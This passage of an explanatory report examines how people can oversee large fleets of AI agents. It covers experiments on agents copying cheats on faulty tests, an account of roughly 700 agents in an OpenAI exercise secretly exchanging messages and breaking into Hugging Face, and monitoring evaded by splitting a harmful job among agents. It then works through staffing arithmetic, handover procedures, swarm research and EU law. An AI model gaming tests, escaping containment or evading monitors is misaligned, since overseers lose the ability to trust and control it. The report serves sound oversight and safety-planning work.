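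Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each saw the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% within three rounds when honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings about the faulty test. Cheating spread to 34% of agents in networks with random links and 26% in networks where neighbours were also linked to one another. The difference suggests that tighter groups slow the spread, but the experiment was too small to establish this.

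The results vary by model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so a company should test the models it uses. All the problems had the same kind of flaw, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. No one knows how often cheating starts by itself in a working fleet.

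A boundary between fleets should therefore limit what each can read as well as what it can write. Two fleets could see each other's finished, tested work without seeing every attempt. Vaid recommends labelling work as accepted only after it passes tests that the agents cannot see. Removing rejected cheats from the shared record also seems sensible, but Vaid lists it as a question for future research. Warnings are worth letting through early, because they worked much better before the system had accepted a cheat than afterwards.

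### Whether to ban large fleets

In *It's the Agents, Stupid!* (2026), Tom Davenport, who co-wrote a book on AI agents, goes much further than setting boundaries between fleets and calls for a legal ban on large swarms. He argues that agents need a person in the loop and that this works only for a small group, "perhaps fewer than ten". Beyond that, he writes, no person or group of people could keep track of what the agents are doing.

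His main example is a test in which OpenAI ran about 1,200 agents. The agents were supposed to work separately but found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 then broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The investigation also supports him. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), the investigators had six days to review more than 70,000 messages and files. They relied heavily on AI agents to read the material, including one that had taken part in the break-in. The investigators don't believe that agent deceived them, but they cannot confirm this.

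The Fermat team's output was even further beyond what a person could read. A third of the September run's total is about 2 billion tokens, or very roughly 1.5 billion words. Reading that at 250 words a minute would take one person about 100,000 hours, or 50 years of full-time work.

Davenport gives no measurement to support the number ten, but it is plausible for someone who wants to follow each agent's work. The Microsoft developers interviewed for *ParallelPilot* mostly ran two to four sessions at once. In *Fences, not Sandboxes* (2026), the programmer Steve Yegge describes running 50 to 60 agents to build a video game, with 18 "officer" agents in charge of different areas. This isn't a clear counterexample, because he has delegated much of the supervision to those officers, which is the kind of arrangement Davenport distrusts, and because a person can run a fleet of that size without knowing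 what it is doing.

Air traffic control partly solves the problem of scale by dividing airspace into sectors, so that each controller follows only about a dozen flights. At ten agents per person, a fleet of 1,000 would need 100 overseers on duty at once. That is expensive, but it is possible if the fleet divides into parts that seldom affect one another.

People can supervise an agent's limits instead of its every action. Engineers at Anthropic describe doing this with sandboxes and controls on outgoing traffic, which restrict what agents can do. An agent's access matters more than the size of its fleet. A single agent using a token with unlimited permissions deleted PocketOS's data, while none of the 1,000 agents behind the gateway had a route to a customer's database. A ban on large fleets would have forbidden those 1,000 agents but allowed the one that deleted the data.

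This reply depends on the limits holding, and the Hugging Face agents got out of a contained exercise. Checking agents one at a time can also miss what they do together, because each piece of a harmful job can look innocent by itself. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cites a case in which Anthropic's monitoring failed because somebody had deliberately split a harmful job among different agents.

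Davenport is right that no one can follow everything a large fleet does. But when people can't follow a fleet's work, it would be better to limit what the fleet can access than to ban it for its size. Large fleets are easiest to justify where software isolates them and can check their results, as in the Fermat run. Where agents have access to live systems and only a person can judge their work, about ten agents per overseer is a sensible starting point.

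### Handing over an agent

When a job passes from one fleet to another, an organisation can move the agent or only the task. Moving only the task is usually safer, because the receiving team starts its own agent from written notes and no agent needs permissions in both fleets.

Vaid's results are another reason to prefer this. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, so the gap shrank from 38 percentage points to 7.

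Useful knowledge can get lost in the same way. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a decision to make and split the crucial facts among them. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time and groups running other models 17% to 36%, while a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. The experiment tested discussion rather than handover notes, but it suggests that a fact known to only one agent may not be passed on unless somebody asks for it. If a job is half finished and its history is hard to write down, it may be better to move the agent itself.

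The following procedure for moving an agent is inferred from air traffic practice and the cases above. Suppose the agent that split the customers' addresses now needs to change the invoicing system, which belongs to another team.

1. **The agent stops at a safe point.** It finishes or undoes its current step, and software then reduces its access to reading. If the job cannot stop partway without locking a table, the handoff waits until the job is done.
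2. **The sending executive passes on the record.** Besides the points in any changeover briefing, it covers who asked for the task, how to undo each of the agent's changes and every credential the agent holds. Rejected shortcuts go to the receiving overseers but stay out of the notes that other agents read.
3. **The receiving team checks and accepts.** Its planner looks for conflicts with agents already working there. Its executive compares the record with the logs of the systems involved, states what the agent will do next and accepts by name. Software records the time, and responsibility passes at that moment.
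4. **Software changes the permissions.** It removes the old ones before it grants the new ones. An agent that held both sets, even briefly, could make a change that neither team would have allowed.
5. **The agent restarts with a small, reversible step.** The sending executive stays reachable until the receiving executive has checked the result.

Until the receiving executive accepts the agent, it belongs to the sending team and may only read what it could read before. Either team can pause it. Silence never counts as acceptance, so if the receiving executive doesn't answer within an agreed time, the sending executive can keep the agent waiting, give it other work within the sending team's boundary, or have it undo what it has done.

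Going through all five steps for every crossing would soon overload both teams, so standing agreements should cover routine crossings, such as reading last month's invoice totals. An agent that only reads those totals stays with its own team. If the teams hand over the same kind of job every day, they should either write a standing agreement for it or move the border so that the job falls on one side.

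## A staffing plan worked through in numbers

Every approval, question and handoff takes someone's time, so a company running a fleet of agents has to work out how many overseers it needs. This hypothetical plan uses assumed figures that keep the arithmetic simple, and no company is known to staff a fleet this way.

### The daytime plan

A fleet of 120 agents raises 240 items an hour, or two per agent. An item is anything that needs a check, such as a proposed command, a plan or a question. Screening software clears 85% of the items, and the other 36 go to a human planner. The planner settles three-quarters of those and passes the rest to the executive.

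| | Planner | Executive |
|---|---|---|
| Items per hour | 36 | 9 |
| Time per item | 75 seconds | 4 minutes |
| Work per hour | 45 minutes | 36 minutes |
| Utilisation | 0.75 | 0.60 |

Most of the saving comes from the software. If people checked all 240 items at 75 seconds each, they would have five hours of work every hour, and the company would need seven planners to keep utilisation at about the same level. But no person sees 204 of the 240 items, so any harmful ones among them go ahead.

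With two people overseeing 120 agents, each is responsible for 60. That is six times the earlier starting point of ten per overseer for agents with access to live systems, so the plan suits only a fleet whose permissions already prevent the worst actions.

### How long items wait

The planner has 15 spare minutes an hour, but items still have to queue because they do not arrive at even intervals. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, has a simple formula for the average delay before somebody starts on an item, where u is utilisation:

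mean wait = service time × u / (1 − u)

An item waits an average of 1.25 × 0.75 / 0.25 = 3.75 minutes for the planner and 4 × 0.60 / 0.40 = 6 minutes for the executive. An item that needs both people takes 15 minutes on average, including just over five minutes of work.

The wait rises steeply as the planner's spare time shrinks. At a utilisation of 0.90, items would wait about 11 minutes, and at 0.95 about 24. If a planner has 15 free minutes an hour and a manager fills ten of them with other work, the wait would rise from under four minutes to nearly 14.

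The formula assumes that items arrive independently at a steady average rate. It also assumes that one person takes them in order, that no item drops out of the queue, and that handling times vary widely, with many short and a few long. Utilisation has to stay below 1 long enough for the queue to settle.

Real fleets will break some of these assumptions. Agents that rely on the same service ask for help at the same time when it fails, as Waymo's cars did in the San Francisco power cut, so waits are longer than the formula predicts. Agents that stop to wait raise no new items, which shortens waits somewhat. Planners can use the formula to rule out hopeless plans, but not to confirm that a plan is safe.

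Even when the assumptions hold, some items wait much longer than average. About one in ten would wait more than 10 minutes for the planner. Of the items that go on to the executive, about one in twelve would wait more than 20 minutes there.

### Which actions have to wait for a person

The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds. In this plan, the planner would open the request nearly four minutes after the agent sent it. If the agent did not wait, the planner could only establish what had gone wrong.

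Any action that can do lasting harm within minutes is therefore too fast for this team to catch, so the agent has to stop before taking it. Examples include deleting data, sending files outside the company, making payments, writing to customers and widening permissions. An edit on a separate branch of the code can go ahead before review, because a developer can still discard it.

*GURU* reports that safety sources from nuclear power, aviation and space also agree on an independent check of every consequential action as the system runs, with a human who can override it. Those sources include research papers, a proposed rule and a standard still in development, so they show broad agreement among specialists more than a settled legal standard.

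Making agents wait for a person idles only a small part of the fleet in an ordinary hour. On average, three items are with the planner, either waiting or in hand, and 1.5 are with the executive. If each one stops an agent, 4.5 of the 120 agents are idle, or less than 4% of the fleet. The company could reasonably stop an agent for every item that reaches a person and make exceptions only where the delay does harm. For example, a customer in a live chat will not wait 15 minutes, and an agent should ask for permission before it locks a database table rather than while it holds the lock.

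### Combining the roles at night

Each item that reaches a person takes an average of 2.25 minutes of work. The planner spends 75 seconds on it, and one item in four also takes the executive four minutes. By day this adds up to 81 minutes of work an hour, so one person doing both jobs would have a utilisation of 1.35. Neither overseer can fully cover the other's break, because 27 minutes of work arrives during a 20-minute break.

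Suppose the volume falls to a third at night, so that 12 items an hour reach a person. One overseer can now do both jobs at a utilisation of 0.45. The same formula shows how quickly this stops working as volume rises:

| Items an hour reaching a person | Utilisation of one person in both roles | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.45 | 1.8 minutes |
| 17 | 0.64 | 4 minutes |
| 20 | 0.75 | 7 minutes |
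| 24 | 0.90 | 20 minutes |
| 27 | 1.01 | Keeps growing |

The company could combine the roles at or below 12 items an hour and separate them above about 17. With a single threshold, random variation in the hourly count would keep moving people in and out of the second seat, and each change requires a briefing. If the underlying rate stayed at 15 items an hour all night, some hours would still bring 11 items and others 19. A single threshold at 15 would then change the roles about every two hours, while thresholds of 12 and 17 would change them about every four. If the supervisor also waited for two quiet hours in a row before combining the roles, they would change about once every 11 hours.

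The delay should apply only to combining, because separating the roles too early merely wastes some of one person's time.

The upper threshold has to be well below 27 items an hour because a second overseer needs time to prepare. The earlier example allowed 18 minutes, including ten for reading up on ten agents. Reading up on all 120 would take two hours, so the second overseer would have to start with the ten or so agents with open questions or risky work. If the second overseer is called at 17 items an hour, the volume can rise by nearly ten items an hour during those 18 minutes before the first overseer is overloaded.

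A sudden jump is harder to handle. If the volume goes straight from 12 items an hour to 36, the count for the past hour takes about 13 minutes to pass 17. The second person is ready 18 minutes after that, when about seven items are waiting. Software that starts agents can shorten this delay by calling the second person as soon as somebody launches a large batch, before the new agents have raised any items.

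Combining the two roles at night also saves less money than it seems to. Two seats filled around the clock take 336 hours a week. If one person covers both roles for 12 hours each night, the total falls to 252. Allowing for breaks, leave and training, an employee might spend 30 hours a week at a console, so the company would need nine people instead of 12. But a second person still has to be within reach at night in case the volume rises, so the company gains only the other work that person can do in the meantime.

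### When the volume doubles

Now suppose the agents raise 480 items an hour during the day. The software still clears 85%, so 72 an hour reach the planner, who can handle 48. The backlog grows by 24 an hour, and after one hour a new item waits about 30 minutes. When the volume returns to normal, the planner can clear only 12 backlogged items an hour, so a one-hour surge takes two more hours to clear.

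The executive may not notice the planner's backlog. Because the planner gets through only 48 items an hour, only 12 reach the executive, whose utilisation rises from 0.60 to 0.80, which is busy but manageable. Meanwhile, an urgent item could be sitting unread in the planner's queue. The executive's screen should therefore show how long the oldest item in that queue has waited.

The company has several ways to respond:

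| Response | People | Planner utilisation | Executive utilisation | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 2 | 1.50 | 0.80 | Backlog grows by 24 an hour |
| Halve the agents' work | 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 | Half the work waits |
| Add a planner | 3 | 0.75 each | 1.20 | Executive falls behind by 3 an hour |
| Divide the fleet, with 5% of items crossing the border | 4 | 0.87 each | 0.60 each | Planners spend time coordinating |
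| Add a planner and an executive, without dividing | 4 | 0.75 each | 0.60 each | Everyone has to know the whole fleet |

Slowing the agents is the quickest response, and the only one that needs no extra staff. The executive can hold back new tasks at once and pause agents that have reached a safe point. Cutting the work by a third would stop the backlog from growing but leave the planner no time to reduce it. Halving the work would restore the normal daytime load, though the backlog would still take time to clear. This response fails when the work cannot wait, for example when the agents are dealing with an outage.

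Adding a planner fixes the first queue but overloads the executive. Two planners who share a queue can handle all 72 items with an average wait of only 1.6 minutes, because whoever is free takes the next one. They pass on 18 items an hour, however, and the executive can handle only 15. The third person would be more useful if trained for both jobs. The work totals 162 minutes an hour, so if three people shared it evenly, each would have a utilisation of 0.90. They could keep this up for an hour or two, but would have no time to recover from anything unexpected.

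Dividing the fleet gives each half its own planner and executive. Each team returns to the normal daytime load, plus the work of coordinating with the other team. Suppose each item that concerns both halves takes each planner an extra two minutes. If 5% of the 72 items concern both halves, each planner spends about seven more minutes an hour, utilisation rises to 0.87, and the average wait goes from under four minutes to about nine. If slightly more than 10% do, both planners are overloaded, so a poor division of the fleet would leave the company falling behind even while paying four people.

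Judged on calculated waits alone, it would be better to leave the fleet whole and have the same four people share the two queues. Waits would be shorter than on a normal day, at 1.6 minutes for a planner and about 2.3 for an executive. But the formula assumes that every overseer can handle every item equally well. In practice, each of the four would have to keep up with 120 agents instead of 60, and the 75 seconds would lengthen as they looked up unfamiliar work. Two planners could also approve conflicting changes.

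For a surge of an hour or two, it makes sense to slow the agents immediately and call in one person who can do both jobs. Dividing the fleet takes longer because somebody has to choose the border and change the permissions. It is worth doing when the higher volume looks likely to last and few items will cross the border.

### Small errors with large effects

The planner's comfortable utilisation of 0.75 depends on the software's clearance rate and the time each item takes, and either estimate could easily be wrong. If the software clears 80% of items instead of 85%, 48 reach the planner and utilisation rises to 1. The same happens if each item takes 100 seconds instead of 75. An update that makes the screening model slightly more cautious could cut the clearance rate to 80% overnight, even if the agents do nothing differently.

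Better screening cuts the planner's workload by less than it cuts the number of items. Suppose the software learns to clear 90%, which sends the planner 12 fewer items an hour. It will probably clear the easiest ones first. If those took 30 seconds each, the remaining 24 take an average of about 98 seconds. The planner has a third fewer items but only 13% less work, and the average wait falls from 3.75 minutes to 3.

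Some items also take far longer than others, which lengthens the average wait. If every item took the executive exactly four minutes, the average wait would be three minutes, half what the simple formula gives. If nine in ten took two minutes and the tenth took 22, the average item would still take four minutes and utilisation would still be 0.60, but the average wait would be almost ten minutes. About three more items arrive while the executive handles a long one. A second person who can take over either the long item or the queue behind it would help more than trying to handle every item faster.

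Utilisation also excludes the time spent watching agents, which is needed even when no items arrive. After dealing with items, the executive has 24 minutes an hour left, or 12 seconds per agent. If a useful look at an agent takes a minute, the executive can check 24 agents an hour and the whole fleet every five hours. An executive who looks idle on a utilisation chart may therefore be doing the only human check on agents that have raised no items. Filling that time with more items would weaken oversight, even though utilisation would rise.

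### One person and 100 robots

The number of agents is a poor guide to how hard their overseer works. The most detailed evidence comes from robots. DARPA, the US military's research agency, spent four years developing swarms of air and ground vehicles that small infantry units might use in cities. DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021) describes the last of six trials, held at an urban training site at Fort Campbell, Tennessee.

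One person, the swarm commander, wore a virtual reality headset and gave orders such as "watch this building". Software usually chose which vehicles to send, and each vehicle planned its own route. Every five seconds, an algorithm estimated the commander's workload from wearable sensor readings such as heart rate, breathing, posture and speech. A score of 60 or more counted as overload.

In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude that one person can. Only 377 of 12,181 workload estimates, about 3%, showed overload, but they were spread over eight of the 12 shifts measured. Oregon State University, where Adams works, says the commanders crossed the overload threshold frequently, "but just for a few minutes at a time".

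Overload was much more frequent than the 3% average in some periods. On the day important visitors came, the commander launched as many vehicles as possible at the start and hurried to free the ones that got stuck, instead of letting them free themselves. In those first 35 minutes, 16% of the estimates showed overload, compared with under 5% for the rest of the shift. A company that judged its staffing by the daily average would likewise overlook its worst half hour.

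Trouble with the tools made more work than the extra vehicles did. The longest overload lasted four minutes and 15 seconds, while the team was restarting its software with only 30 simulated vehicles after failures in the communications network. Later in the same shift, the commander had more than 100 simulated vehicles at work, and the workload estimates mostly stayed in the normal range.

The commanders' accounts fit this pattern. When they could not rely on the software to choose vehicles, they found picking individual ones by hand tedious and error-prone. One recalled "flying blind" when the positions on the display were at least half a minute out of date. Both mentioned the burden of talking to colleagues outside the headset. In the hypothetical plan, similar trouble would lengthen handling times, and 25 extra seconds per item would be enough to overload the planner.

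In the final shift, two commanders split the area between them. The one wearing the sensors never reached the overload threshold and felt that the workload had fallen. The other felt that it had risen, partly because it was hard to tell whose orders had caused an event near the boundary. This one commander's experience suggests that dividing a fleet adds coordination work, but the evidence is thin because communications failed repeatedly during the shift and nobody measured the second commander's workload.

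Adams and colleagues had only two commanders to study, and both had helped to develop the system. The algorithm could not measure visual workload, which probably matters a great deal in a headset, so the researchers estimated it with a model. Stress also seems to have inflated some of the scores. One person commanded the swarm, but other staff changed batteries, watched for safety problems and relayed messages. The study measured how hard the commanders were working but not how many problems they missed, which an employer of agent overseers would most need to know.

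Four minutes of overload would do little harm in the hypothetical plan if the agents with risky actions were already waiting, but it would matter a great deal if the company relied on the executive to spot a bad action and press stop.

### What EU law requires of overseers

The EU's AI Act sets duties for human oversight but no staffing numbers. The main oversight duties cover only high-risk systems and fall on the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it.

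Providers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people who do this must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
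- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must monitor the system, and if they have reason to think it presents a risk as the Act defines it, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. They must also report serious incidents and keep the system's logs for at least six months. Within these limits, they can organise their staff as they choose.

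Neither article applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, and the high-risk rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as access to education and the administration of justice, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates. A system already on the market by then comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

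A fleet of coding agents may never come under these articles. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) conclude in *Regulating AI Agents* that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. Any company that uses AI at work already has a lighter duty to take measures to support its staff's AI literacy, though since July the Act has stated that nobody has to guarantee a particular level.

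If the 120 agents were doing high-risk work, such as deciding on university applications, the plan would easily meet some of the Act's requirements. The executive can pause agents, and software can bring them to a safe stop. The lone overseer at night would need the authority to stop the whole fleet without waking a manager. It is less clear whether people "effectively" oversee a system when they never see 85% of the items it raises. The Act requires measures that match the risk, the system's autonomy and the context, so this would probably depend on what the software is allowed to clear. Gardhouse and colleagues think the Act's approach to oversight suits agents poorly, because companies build agents to work largely without people.

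The duty on automation bias also looks weak for a team like this one. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, finds that the Act puts this duty on providers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. In the plan, the deployer sets much of the context. A planner with 75 seconds per item and a growing queue has a strong reason to accept whatever the software suggests, however well the provider has explained the danger.

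The Act does require a second person for one use, the remote identification of people from biometric data such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. The hypothetical team could not meet that standard, because spending 75 seconds to confirm each of the 27 items that the planner now settles alone would raise the executive's utilisation from 0.60 to 1.16.

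### What to measure before trusting the figures

A company can replace every assumption in the plan with its own data. It should measure:

- how many items arrive in each 15-minute period, including the busiest, and how many of them share a cause
- what share the software clears for each kind of action, and how many harmful items it misses
- how long people take over each item, including the time to read the background, with the full spread as well as the average
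- what share the planner passes on, and whether that changes when the queue is long
- how long items actually wait, especially the slowest 5%, and what the agents do in the meantime
- how long a second person needs from the call until they can make decisions
- how many items concern more than one fleet, and how much time each takes to coordinate
- how many planted faults overseers catch when it is quiet, when it is busy and after several hours on duty

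The planted faults matter most because every other figure could improve while oversight gets worse. A planner who stops reading carefully will cut handling time, which shortens the queue and lowers utilisation.

Timing too few items can make the estimated wait badly wrong. Suppose the company times 100 items and finds an average of 75 seconds. If handling times vary as widely as the formula assumes, the true average could plausibly be anywhere from 60 to 90 seconds. The average wait would be 1.5 minutes at 60 seconds and 13.5 minutes at 90. With 1,600 timed items, which this planner would handle in a little over 44 hours, the plausible range for the wait narrows to between three and five minutes.

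The figures will also go out of date. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, reviewed 240 documented testing practices and found that evidence about agents can go out of date without an announced update, because agents accumulate memory and may start using new tools. They suggest deciding in advance what conditions make a test result expire, and naming someone to handle the remaining uncertainty. They also warn that having an operator present does not show that anyone is overseeing the system, although they left methods for testing this to later research.

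The company running the hypothetical fleet could treat its staffing figures as expired whenever it changes the agents' model, the screening software or the permissions, and after three months in any case. Until someone remeasures them, the company could run fewer agents. With 96 agents instead of 120, about 29 items an hour would reach the planner, who could spend up to two minutes on each before falling behind.
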